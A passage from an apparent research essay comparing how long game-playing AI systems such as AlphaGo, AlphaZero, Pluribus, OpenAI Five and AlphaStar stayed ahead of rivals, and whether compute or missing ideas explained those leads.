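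The speeds listed in the follow-up suggest that even 1997 may be too late. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 could examine 6,200 positions a second, or about 1.1 million in three minutes, the usual time for a move in a championship game. At that many positions per move, the measured rating was about 3200.

These ratings come from games between programs and may not carry over exactly to games against people. The first experiment also gave Stockfish the same amount of memory throughout, which may have been more than the old machines had. For years before 2000, the computer speeds it assumed could be off by a factor of a few. On the other hand, nobody had adapted Stockfish to such old machines. The exact year is uncertain, but both experiments indicate that a PC owner in 1997 needed better software more than a faster computer. That software did not have to use a neural network like the one in DeepMind's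 later AlphaZero. Leela Chess Zero, which does use one, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3000 on an old PC.

A third post, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), tested old software on a modern computer. Rebel 6, a version of a leading 1990s PC program, lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Similarly priced processors became only about eight times faster over those years, so better software accounted for half or more of the improvement. The games in that comparison were all fast, and the proportions might differ at championship speed.

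### The ideas that were missing

If a 1997 PC could have played at Kasparov's level, nobody found the necessary ideas until some years later. This is some evidence against the view that good ideas soon occur to several groups, but it does not show that IBM had an insight its rivals lacked. IBM did not have Stockfish's methods either, and it relied on hardware partly because nobody had them. Alpha-beta search was decades old, and Hsu took the basic design of his move generator from Belle, a chess machine Bell Laboratories had built by the early 1980s. He also published a detailed description of the Deep Blue chip two years after the match.

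The missing ideas were probably many small ones. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracked the rating of the best program on the Swedish list from 1984 to 2018 and found that it rose steadily. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of ordinary progress, and some of it came from a switch to faster computers by the association that runs the list. If PC programs had lacked one great insight, its discovery should have produced a much larger jump.

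Finding small improvements takes a lot of computing, because a programmer needs many games to tell whether a change has helped. Stockfish's developers test a change by playing thousands of fast games, typically with 30 seconds a side. A thousand such games take about 17 hours on a modern PC with four cores. A 500 MHz Pentium III from 1999 would have needed about six weeks to search as many positions. Programmers at the time could test with shorter searches, and they did improve their programs every year, but they could not have come close to Stockfish's pace. A 1997 PC was probably fast enough to run a champion's program, but much too slow to develop one the way Stockfish's developers later did.

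## Expensive training: AlphaGo, AlphaZero and their rivals

A rival can know exactly how a system works and still be unable to afford the computing needed to train its own. Deep Blue needed special hardware whenever it played. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played on a single machine, but its strongest version had learned from 29 million games against itself. DeepMind published its Go methods in detail but did not release the code or trained networks. Its programs are therefore a good test of how long training costs can hold back rivals who know the methods.

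### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 80. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting pieces, but nobody had found a good formula for scoring a Go position.

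The best Go programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, they played many fast, partly random games from there to the end and counted the wins, focusing increasingly on the moves that had done best. By 2015 they played like strong amateurs.

DeepMind added neural networks to this search. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained them in three stages:

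1. A policy network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions. It guessed 57 percent of moves correctly in games it had not seen, while the best network from any other group managed 44 percent.
2. A copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself, and training made its winning moves more likely. It then beat the original in over 80 percent of games.
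3. A value network learned to predict the winner from a position. Its 30 million examples each came from a different self-play game. When the team had used many positions from each human game, the network had simply memorised the results.

During a game, AlphaGo used the networks to guide its search. It repeated the following steps many times for each move:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the moves with the highest value of *Q* + *u*. *Q* is a move's average result so far. The bonus *u* is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the probability the policy network gives the move and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore begins with moves that look natural and gradually shifts to those that turn out well.
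2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the search tree, add it and use the policy network to assign a probability to each legal move.
3. Score the new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast game played to the end.
4. Use that score to update *Q* and *N* for every move on the path.

After searching, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often. Running on one machine, it won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Its Elo rating was 2890, while the strongest of the others, Crazy Stone, was rated 1929. Without the value network, AlphaGo's rating fell to 2416, so roughly half of its advantage came from that network and the rest from better move prediction and other improvements.

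### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero removed

The first AlphaGo learned from human games, and its programmers also gave the networks useful features of a position, such as how many stones a move would capture. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used neither in AlphaGo Zero, which they described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They also merged the policy and value networks into one and dropped the fast simulated games played to the end.

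AlphaGo Zero started with random play and improved by repeating a loop:

1. It played games against itself, with a search of 1,600 simulations before each move.
2. For each position, it recorded how often the search had tried each move (π) and who eventually won (*z*, which is +1 or −1).
3. Training adjusted the network so that its move probabilities *p* came closer to π and its predicted result *v* came closer to *z*.
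4. If the new network won at least 55 percent of 400 test games against the current best, it took over the self-play.

Step 3 minimises (*z* − *v*)² − πᵀ log *p* + *c*‖θ‖². The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second shrinks as the network gives more probability to the moves the search favoured. The third penalises extreme values of the network's parameters, θ. The loop works because a search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network learns to choose those moves immediately, which improves the next search.

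*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) attributes most of the program's strength to this new training method. The network's design also mattered a great deal. When the team trained different networks on the same games, switching to a newer type called a residual network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the program's two networks into one added about 600 more.

In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which dropped most of what was still specific to Go in AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero had turned each position into eight training examples by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't work in chess. AlphaZero did without this, allowed for draws and used nearly the same settings for every game. It also updated a single network continually, with no test games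 between versions. DeepMind trained separate copies for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Each used 5,000 of Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), to generate games.

### The results, October 2015 to December 2017

DeepMind named the early versions of AlphaGo after their human opponents. The ratings below come from DeepMind's own tournament, played at five seconds a move. GPUs are graphics processors, the chips that most groups use for neural networks.

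| Date | Version | Result | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
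| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Beat Ke Jie, first in the world rankings, 3–0 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 | 4 TPUs | – |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days' training | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| December 2017 | AlphaZero | Beat the 3-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 | 4 TPUs | – |

DeepMind had two of these results well before it announced them. It kept the Fan Hui match secret until 27 January 2016, when it published its method. *Nature* received the AlphaGo Zero paper on 7 April 2017, six months before publication and several weeks before the match with Ke Jie. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after that match, although it already had a much stronger program.

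### The rivals

Facebook was working on a similar program before DeepMind's announcement. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) combined a network that predicts moves with Monte Carlo tree search. Their program, Darkforest, was about as strong as Zen and Crazy Stone, two of the best commercial programs, and came third in an online tournament in January 2016. It had no value network and was far weaker than AlphaGo.

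Yoji Ojima, the Japanese programmer behind Zen, turned to deep learning after seeing AlphaGo's matches. In March 2016, Zen beat the professional Koichi Kobayashi with a handicap of three stones, a large head start. That November the new version, DeepZenGo, played Cho Chikun, another leading professional, with no handicap. It lost the match 2–1, but its one win made it the first program other than AlphaGo to beat a top player in an even game.

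The Chinese company Tencent reportedly began work on Fine Art in early 2016 and reached professional strength by the end of the year. In March 2017, Fine Art won the UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament in Tokyo, with DeepZenGo second. Both programs then beat the Japanese professional Ichiriki Ryo without a handicap. Fine Art had also won several online games against Ke Jie. In December 2017, it beat DeepZenGo in the final of the tournament that succeeded the UEC Cup.

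On 25 October 2017, a week after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, an open-source replication. Volunteers trained it by running self-play games on their own computers. Tencent released its own replication, PhoenixGo, in 2018. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that PhoenixGo came with a trained network, so other people could use it without repeating the training.

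Facebook later replicated AlphaZero. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that a prototype trained in April 2018 won all 20 games against four professionals from the world's top 30, including the players ranked third and fifth. The program ran on one GPU and took up to 50 seconds a move, while its opponents had no time limit. The team had changed the code during the prototype's training, so nobody could repeat that run. They later trained a new model from scratch on 2,000 GPUs. It became superhuman after nine days and was eventually about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype.

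Several companies and research groups published little about their programs, which makes their progress hard to date. Golaxy, from a Chinese research group, won the UEC Cup in December 2019 and could predict the final score of a game. By then, open-source programs were already stronger than ELF OpenGo.

### A separate lead for each version

None of these programs ever played AlphaGo, so we have to judge when a rival matched it by comparing how each did against human players. The date depends on how much proof we require.

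| Version and date of announcement | Earliest plausible match | Lead | Stronger evidence of a match | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, January 2016 | Fine Art reaches professional strength, end of 2016 | 11 months | Fine Art and DeepZenGo beat Ichiriki, March 2017 | 14 months |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | Fine Art has beaten Ke Jie online, March 2017 | 12 months | ELF prototype wins 20–0, April 2018 | 25 months |
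| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | ELF prototype, April 2018 | 15 months | Unclear | – |
| AlphaGo Zero (3-day), October 2017 | ELF prototype, April 2018 | 6 months | Facebook publishes the full ELF run, February 2019 | 16 months |
| AlphaZero (in Go), December 2017 | ELF prototype, April 2018 | 4 months | Facebook publishes the full ELF run, February 2019 | 14 months |

The leads range from about half a year to about two years, partly because some rivals started better prepared than others. In January 2016 they had to learn AlphaGo's method, find the people and machines, and write most of the software. By October 2017 Facebook already had a Go program and a general system for training game-playing programs. Following AlphaGo Zero took six months, roughly the time a prepared company with plenty of GPUs needed to implement a published method.

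The standard of proof makes almost as much difference. Fine Art's online wins over Ke Jie suggest that Tencent had matched AlphaGo Lee within a year, but these were several wins among many games on a public server, which is weaker evidence than a formal match. If we instead require a rival to beat top professionals consistently under conditions generous to the professionals, AlphaGo Lee's lead is about two years. I put more weight on the shorter figure because two rival programs were already beating strong professionals without a handicap by March 2017.

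Results against people also stop being useful for judging a program's strength once it almost always wins. A player who wins 86 percent of games has about a 5 percent chance of winning 20 in a row, and one who wins 95 percent has about the same chance of winning 60 in a row. ELF's prototype and AlphaGo Master could therefore differ greatly in strength despite their perfect records. Tian and colleagues called their final model "arguably comparable" to the smaller networks in the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers. AlphaGo Zero reached Master's level only after 21 days of training with a larger network, so ELF may never have matched Master.

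DeepMind's lead is also longer when measured from when it had the program rather than when it announced it. DeepMind had AlphaGo Zero by April 2017, about a year before ELF's prototype, which is twice the gap between the public dates.

### GPU-days: ELF OpenGo and KataGo

One GPU working for one day provides one GPU-day of compute. ELF OpenGo's best-known figures, 2,000 GPUs for nine days, come to 18,000 GPU-days.

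*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) then described a stronger program, KataGo, trained with far less computing. David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, used an average of about 27 Nvidia V100 GPUs for 19 days, or about 513 GPU-days. Wu reported a fiftyfold saving, but the earlier program's 18,000 GPU-days on the same model of chip were only about 35 times as many.

The difference comes from whether ELF's training is counted to the end of its 16-day run or to the point shortly before the end from which the team chose its final model.

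| Point in ELF's training | GPU-days | Ratio to KataGo's 513 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman play, 9 days | 18,000 | 35 |
| Final model, 13 to 14 days | 26,000–28,000 | 51–55 |
| End of the run, 16 days | 32,000 | 62 |

The factor of 50 is fairer, because KataGo beat ELF's final model. It won 60 to 64 percent of the games in three 400-game matches with different limits on thinking time. Wu also compared how many positions the programs' networks had evaluated during self-play, adjusting for network size, and again found a factor of about 50. This comparison is less affected by inefficient hardware or software, though Wu calls it crude.

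Some of the saving came from ELF's team having trained for longer than necessary. Tian and colleagues noticed afterwards that they could probably have halved the number of training steps and reached similar strength. Most of it came from a collection of improvements to the method, which Wu tested by removing them one at a time in two-day runs:

- AlphaZero learns who won from a single result per game, so it benefits from many games, but it learns good moves best from slow, careful searches. KataGo searched deeply on only a quarter of turns and quickly on the rest. Without this, training to the same strength took 1.37 times as long.
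- As well as the winner, KataGo's network predicted the final score and who would own each point on the board. If it had misjudged one corner, training could correct that particular mistake. Removing these predictions made training take 1.65 times as long.
- A change to the network let it take the whole board into account when judging a local area. This was worth a factor of 1.60.
- KataGo's network received some extra information about Go, such as which stones the opponent could capture in a long forced sequence. This and some small shortcuts near the end of the game were worth a factor of 1.55.

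Two other techniques, one for exploring unusual moves and one for predicting the opponent's reply, contributed factors of 1.25 and 1.30. The six factors multiply to about 9. Wu thinks this is an underestimate, since several of the techniques were becoming more useful when the short runs ended. Differences in software probably explain part of the rest.

### Was compute the barrier?

The best evidence that a lack of compute held rivals back after October 2017 is the contest between Leela Zero and the prototype of Facebook's ELF. Both teams were following DeepMind's published methods. Leela Zero had started first and had trained for six months on volunteers' computers. With equal time limits, the prototype beat the latest Leela Zero network 980–18. The simplest explanation is that Facebook had far more GPUs, which let it train a larger network on more games in less time.

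DeepMind's papers also left out details, which made some extra work for rivals. Tian and colleagues list missing settings, including how strongly the search should favour moves it has tried less often. Another setting stops parallel searches from crowding onto the same move, and a poor value for it reduced the program's win rate to 22 percent against an otherwise identical copy. But a team could find good values by trying a handful of them. Leela Zero also had bugs that slowed the first 10 to 15 percent of its training. These problems explain some delay, but probably not a result as lopsided as 980–18.

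KataGo is evidence that better ideas could have replaced most of the missing compute. If renting a GPU had cost $2 an hour, training ELF's final model would have cost about $1.3 million, and training KataGo about $25,000. Many university groups could have afforded $25,000 in 2017, but they didn't yet know how to do the training that cheaply. Some of the techniques were already public. Facebook's Darkforest had been predicting future moves since 2015, and other researchers had tried predicting who would own each point. Wu was the first to combine them with AlphaZero's training method, 16 months after the AlphaGo Zero paper.

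The claim that rivals lacked compute, not ideas, is right only if we treat the published method as fixed. A group that used DeepMind's method unchanged needed thousands of processors. Facebook had them and caught up quickly. Everyone else needed either a similar budget or Wu's improvements to the method.

Compute is also a poor explanation for the first AlphaGo's lead. DeepMind trained its networks on 50 GPUs for about 29 days in all, or 1,450 GPU-days. This leaves out failed experiments and the computing needed to generate the self-play games, but Facebook could surely have afforded something similar in 2015. Facebook's program, Darkforest, had much of the same basic design but lacked AlphaGo's value network and more accurate move prediction. DeepMind probably also had a larger team, since its paper had 20 authors and Darkforest's had two.

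A second group also discovered the main idea behind AlphaGo Zero. In 2017, Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber published Expert Iteration, in which a network learns from the results of a tree search and then guides a better search. They demonstrated it on Hex, a much simpler board game than Go. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) lists Expert Iteration among the ingredients of AlphaGo Zero. This fits the view that several groups soon find a good idea, but their work did not produce a Go program to rival DeepMind's.

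Even with KataGo's methods, more compute kept producing stronger programs. By 2022, KataGo's networks had received over 15,000 GPU-days of training, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). That is about 30 times the original run's total and nearly as much as ELF needed to become superhuman.

### What experts expected before 2016

There is little evidence that experts had long thought any well-funded team could beat professionals at Go. If they had, AlphaGo's lead would mostly show that nobody else had paid for the attempt. In the paper introducing the first AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed the feat was at least a decade away. DeepMind had some interest in making its achievement look hard, but the paper cites earlier writing on computer Go, and the programs of the time needed handicaps of several stones to beat professionals.

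Feng-hsiung Hsu, the designer of Deep Blue's chips, was more optimistic. He predicted in 2007 that a machine could beat the best Go players within ten years. He was right about the timing, but he expected the machine to use the kind of brute-force search that Deep Blue had used. His forecast therefore doesn't show that experts already knew what a funded team should build.

A forecast of ten years may also have assumed that computer Go would remain a small field. Ojima was the main developer of Zen, and Rémi Coulom wrote Crazy Stone alone. Their programs had improved for years without a large company's support. Tencent went from a new project to professional strength in less than a year, which suggests that money and staff could achieve a lot, but it started after DeepMind had published a working design. It is reasonable to think that a larger effort would have produced a professional-level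 program earlier than experts expected, but there is little evidence that the experts said so at the time.

### Chess after AlphaZero

AlphaZero's chess results set off a similar race, but the eventual winner used a different method. In their December 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It passed Stockfish's level after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games.

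The conditions probably favoured AlphaZero. Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, and both programs had to spend exactly one minute on each move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions. DeepMind answered these objections in December 2018 with a 1,000-game match under more normal conditions. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest.

Volunteers had started Leela Chess Zero in early 2018, using the same approach as Leela Zero. In February 2019 it lost the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the leading contest between chess programs, to Stockfish, 50.5–49.5. In May 2019, 17 months after the AlphaZero paper, it beat Stockfish 53.5–46.5 in the next final. It may have matched AlphaZero sooner, because the Stockfish it beat was newer and stronger than the version AlphaZero had faced.

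Stockfish's developers then adopted a neural network of their own in August 2020 and released it in Stockfish 12 that September. Yu Nasu had devised this kind of network for shogi in 2018. It is small, and after each move it recalculates only the part the move affects, so it runs quickly on an ordinary processor. Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search and used the network to score positions. The network could learn from positions Stockfish had already evaluated, which avoided the computation needed to start from random play. That autumn Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero 54.5–45.5 in the championship final, without needing a GPU to play.

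## Results that nobody tried to match: StarCraft, Dota, poker and other games

Companies and volunteers raced to match AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Several other game-playing systems became famous in the same decade, and some seem to have gone unmatched for years. In most of these games, there is much less evidence that anyone with enough money and skill was trying to catch up.

A lead lasts for the time before a rival starts work plus the time the rival then needs to match the result. If a rival waits four years and takes six months, the lead is four and a half years, but only the six months reflect how hard the result was to match. A lead is uncontested when no capable, funded rival ever starts, so it can last for decades without being evidence of difficulty.

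In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, asked online for examples of companies or research projects at least three years ahead of their nearest competitors. He was writing about whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest, so he had little interest in niche technologies where nobody else wanted to compete.

One reply was that such cases are hard to exclude, because a project that is far ahead can look like one that has gone in an odd direction. NASA was nominally 50 years ahead in sending people to the Moon, but others had lost interest because there seemed to be little to gain. A well-funded competitor that is three years behind may be waiting to see whether the result is worth the cost. Another person suggested Google's search engine as an example. DuckDuckGo had been competing with it for over a decade, but with far less money, so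 its failure to catch up doesn't show how long a well-funded rival would have needed.

### Signs that rivals tried

Four kinds of evidence help to show whether a lead was contested:

- Funded teams are the most direct sign. The budget for the project matters more than the company's total wealth, since a large company may give an experiment only a dozen people and a few machines.
- Entries in competitions show that people are interested in a problem, though not how much they can spend on it.
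- Published failures show that somebody tried and where the attempt went wrong. Researchers seldom publish them, so a lack of them proves little.
- Commercial value gives rivals a motive. It can also give them a reason to keep a success quiet.

The original system's strength also matters, because a system that plays at the level of a strong human is easier to match than a superhuman one. Three of the six systems below were not superhuman.

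| System and date | Game | Best-known result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus, January 2017 | Two-player poker | Beat four specialist professionals over 120,000 hands | Superhuman |
| OpenAI Five, April 2019 | Dota 2, with 17 of 117 characters | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Superhuman in most games, but some teams beat it |
| Pluribus, July 2019 | Six-player poker | Beat professionals in two formats, over 10,000 hands each | Superhuman |
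| AlphaStar, October 2019 | StarCraft II | Ranked above 99.8 percent of active players | Strong human |
| Cicero, November 2022 | Diplomacy | Finished in the top 10 percent of regular players in an online league | Strong human |
| DeepNash, December 2022 | Stratego | Ranked in the top three on an online games site | Strong human |

### Poker: Libratus and Pluribus

A poker player who bets only with strong cards reveals their strength by betting. The value of a bet therefore depends on how often the player makes the same bet with weak cards, so a program has to plan for hands it doesn't hold. Poker programs usually aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows such a strategy can't lose on average, provided the players take turns in any position the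 rules favor.

Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe how Libratus approximated a Nash equilibrium in three stages:

1. Before the match, it played a simplified game against itself, treating similar hands and similar bets as identical. This produced a rough strategy, called the blueprint.
2. Late in each hand, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the situation it was in, including the exact size of the opponent's bet. The new strategy had to fit the blueprint, so that the opponent could not gain by steering the game towards that situation.
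3. Each night, it worked out better replies to some of the bet sizes its opponents had used most and added them to the blueprint.

Libratus won by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, which came to $1.78 million in chips over 20 days. Communications of the ACM reports that the program used about 25 million core hours (one core hour is one processor core running for an hour) on a supercomputer, including the overnight work.

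This lead was contested. Developers entered their programs in an Annual Computer Poker Competition, and a separate group built DeepStack, which used an algorithm similar to Libratus's second stage. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that the DeepStack team developed this algorithm independently and at the same time. But they say that DeepStack beat only professionals who did not specialise in two-player poker, and that nobody had shown it could beat the best earlier programs. Brown and Sandholm were competitors of the DeepStack team, but their objections are fair reasons to doubt that DeepStack matched Libratus. The case still supports the view that several groups soon reach the same idea.

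Two years later, Brown and Sandholm introduced Pluribus in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. They tested it in the six-player game, where playing a Nash equilibrium no longer guarantees that a player won't lose. Against five professionals at a time, Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. When one professional faced five copies of Pluribus, the copies won 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. The evidence is weaker than for Libratus, but both results were statistically significant.

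Computing the blueprint for Pluribus took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours. Renting that much computing would have cost about $144. Libratus used about 2,000 times as many core hours, though that figure also includes computing done during play.

Better algorithms explain much of the saving. Both programs learned by counterfactual regret minimisation. After each simulated hand, the program calculates how much more it would have won with each alternative choice. It adds the difference to a running total for that choice, called its regret, and makes high-regret choices more often in later hands. The program plays the first hands at random, so the regrets from them are a poor guide to good play. In the original method, the influence of the first round of training after *T* rounds is 1/*T*. Pluribus gave later rounds more weight during the early part of training, which reduces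 that influence to 2/(*T*(*T* + 1)). After 1,000 rounds, it is about one part in 500,000 instead of one in 1,000.

Pluribus also needed less computation during play. Libratus waited until it could calculate to the end of the hand, which takes too much computation with six players. Pluribus looked only part of the way ahead, then assumed that each player would choose one of four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or a version of it that folded, called or raised more often. This let it play on two ordinary processors.

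Pluribus shows that an advance can go unmatched without being expensive. If no other group publishes a match for years, a shortage of compute can't be the reason. But the $144 compute cost leaves out important development costs. Most of the program's code came from earlier work in Sandholm's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, so a rival would have needed to write its own or start from other poker software.

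Brown and Sandholm published outlines of Pluribus's main algorithms but withheld the code because people play poker for money. Anyone who built an equally strong program could use it to win money online and would have good reason not to tell the other players, so the lack of published rivals is poor evidence that nobody has matched Pluribus.

### Dota 2: OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is an online game between two teams of five. Each player controls a character called a hero, and a team wins by destroying a particular building in the enemy base. Players can see only the parts of the map near their own team. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and in that time OpenAI's program chose an action for each hero about 20,000 times.

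*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes training OpenAI Five by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes better-rewarded actions more likely. Five copies of one neural network controlled the team. They played 80 percent of their games against the latest version of themselves and the rest against older versions. The network earned rewards for winning and for smaller successes such as collecting resources, minus the other team's rewards.

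OpenAI's main contribution was to use existing techniques on a much larger scale. At its peak, the training used 1,536 GPUs to update the network, plus many other machines to run the games. The run lasted ten months and used 770 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day.

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 at Dota 2. OpenAI then let the public play it for four days, and it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but it still won 99 percent of the rest. Twenty-nine teams beat it, in a total of 42 games. Brown and Sandholm report that people learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft programs as they gained experience. They suggest this may be because the training methods were not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium.

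OpenAI also restricted the game to 17 of its 117 heroes and removed items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules decided the order in which the program's heroes bought items.

OpenAI's second attempt gives some idea of how much computing a rival might have needed to match the result. Over the ten months, the team had changed the network or the rules it could handle more than twenty times, carrying over what the program had learned each time. They then trained a new network from scratch with the final design. This took 150 petaflop/s-days of computing, about a fifth of the original total, and the new network beat the old one in over 98 percent of games. A rival with the finished software could have saved as much computing, but one with only the paper would have had to rebuild the software first.

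There was little commercial reason to spend that much. The main Dota 2 tournament of 2019 offered over $35 million in prizes, but only to human teams. The game also keeps changing. Its publisher released one new version so late that Berner and colleagues switched to it eight days before the match with OG. A later program that beat the champions of its day would have been playing a somewhat different game, and it would clearly have surpassed OpenAI's only if it handled the full set of heroes. Even if nobody equaled the result for years, that would therefore be weak evidence that it was hard to equal.

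### Stratego and Diplomacy

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em. The methods that worked in poker must track every hand an opponent might hold, which is impossible with this many arrangements.

DeepMind's DeepNash played Stratego at the level of strong humans. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes the industrial work on the game as a multi-year effort by dozens of researchers that cost millions of dollars in computing and still did not surpass the best humans. The paper's own program, Ataraxos, cost a few thousand dollars to train.

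Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, lost one and drew four, even though Niemeijer could look for weaknesses between games and the program could not adapt. In August 2025 it won 38 of 40 games against people attending the world championship.

DeepNash went unmatched for 32 months if we count to the championship games, or 35 months if we count to the publication of the Ataraxos paper. The two programs did not play each other, but Ataraxos decisively beat the best human players, which DeepNash had not done.

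A shortage of compute can't explain the long delay, since many university groups could have spent a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos depended on a better way of learning from self-play. When players hide information, each new strategy can lead to a counter-strategy, and training may cycle through them without improving. Sokota and colleagues limited this by starting with large changes to the strategy and strong restraints, then reducing both together as training went on. A second network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program used these guesses to generate likely positions and tried out possible moves in them.

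Sokota and other colleagues had published the idea of coordinating the changes and restraints in 2023, so other groups could have read it two years before the match with Niemeijer. They may have tried and failed, or not cared enough about Stratego to try. Without published failures we can't tell, so this is only weak evidence that the remaining ideas were hard to find.

Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which people negotiate alliances in private conversation. It combined a language model with a program that planned moves. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. A group that wanted to match it today could start from much better language models than Meta had in 2022, so the time since then is weak evidence of how hard Cicero would be to match.

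### StarCraft II: rivals with much less money

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, usually without seeing most of what their opponent is doing. Each player picks one of three sides, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units. DeepMind (2019) noted that researchers had held StarCraft AI competitions since 2009. Most early entries relied on hand-written rules and search, and none came close to the best humans.

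DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human games, which made it better than 84 percent of active players. Ordinary self-play was not enough to improve it further. As in rock-paper-scissors, a program can learn to beat its latest version while losing the ability to beat older ones. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a "League" of programs that solved much of this problem. The main programs were trained to beat all the others. Other programs, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in the main programs, which then had to learn to fix them.

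An early version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, beat two professionals 5–0 and 5–1 in matches announced in January 2019. The final version, that October, played all three sides, with a restricted view of the map and tighter limits on how fast it could act. It reached Grandmaster, the top league on the official server. One of the two professionals said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

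Several groups followed:

| Program | Date | Side played | Results against people | Computing compared with AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft Commander (inspir.ai) | June 2020 | Terran | Beat two professional champions, 2–0 each | About a tenth |
| TStarBot-X (Tencent) | November 2020 | Zerg | Beat two Grandmaster players, 7–0 and 4–1 | Generated and processed games at 1/73 and 1/30 of the speed |
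| DI-star (SenseTime) | June 2022 | Not stated | Equal to top professionals, according to the company | Not stated |
| ROA-Star (Tencent) | 2023 | Protoss | 35 wins and 30 losses against four professionals | About 1/7 to 1/4 for each program in training |

StarCraft Commander matched the January 2019 version of AlphaStar. Wang and Peng (2019), in *SCC*, demonstrated it at "competitive human level" later that year, and it beat the two champions 17 months after DeepMind's announcement. Like the first AlphaStar, it played one side on one map. Wang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *SCC*, say that they adopted AlphaStar's main ideas but had to work out many details themselves.

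Whether anyone has matched the October version is harder to settle. Huang, Wu and colleagues object in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that StarCraft Commander had no speed limit and acted much faster than people. Its developers considered its average of around 400 actions a minute comparable to that of top players. SenseTime (2022) published DI-star's code but gave no match scores in its announcement.

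ROA-Star did have speed limits and faced much tougher tests. It beat herO, then the second-ranked Protoss professional, 3–2. Three other professionals each played it 20 times and could look for weaknesses. It won one series 12–8 and drew the other two. Huang and colleagues call it superhuman, but its win rate fell as the professionals learned how it played, and its overall record of 35 wins in 65 games is closer to parity. This record is enough to match AlphaStar in Protoss-versus-Protoss games, about four years after the October announcement.

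None of these tests covered every matchup among the game's three races. StarCraft Commander, TStarBot-X and ROA-Star also had no access to the official server, which DeepMind had used in cooperation with the game's publisher, so they could not have earned a comparable ranking however well they played.

Tencent's first attempt to reproduce AlphaStar is the best evidence of what held rivals back. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, began by rebuilding AlphaStar's method with 144 GPUs, while DeepMind had used 3,072 TPU cores. In each of several runs, the main program settled on one of two early attacks within days and stopped exploring other strategies.

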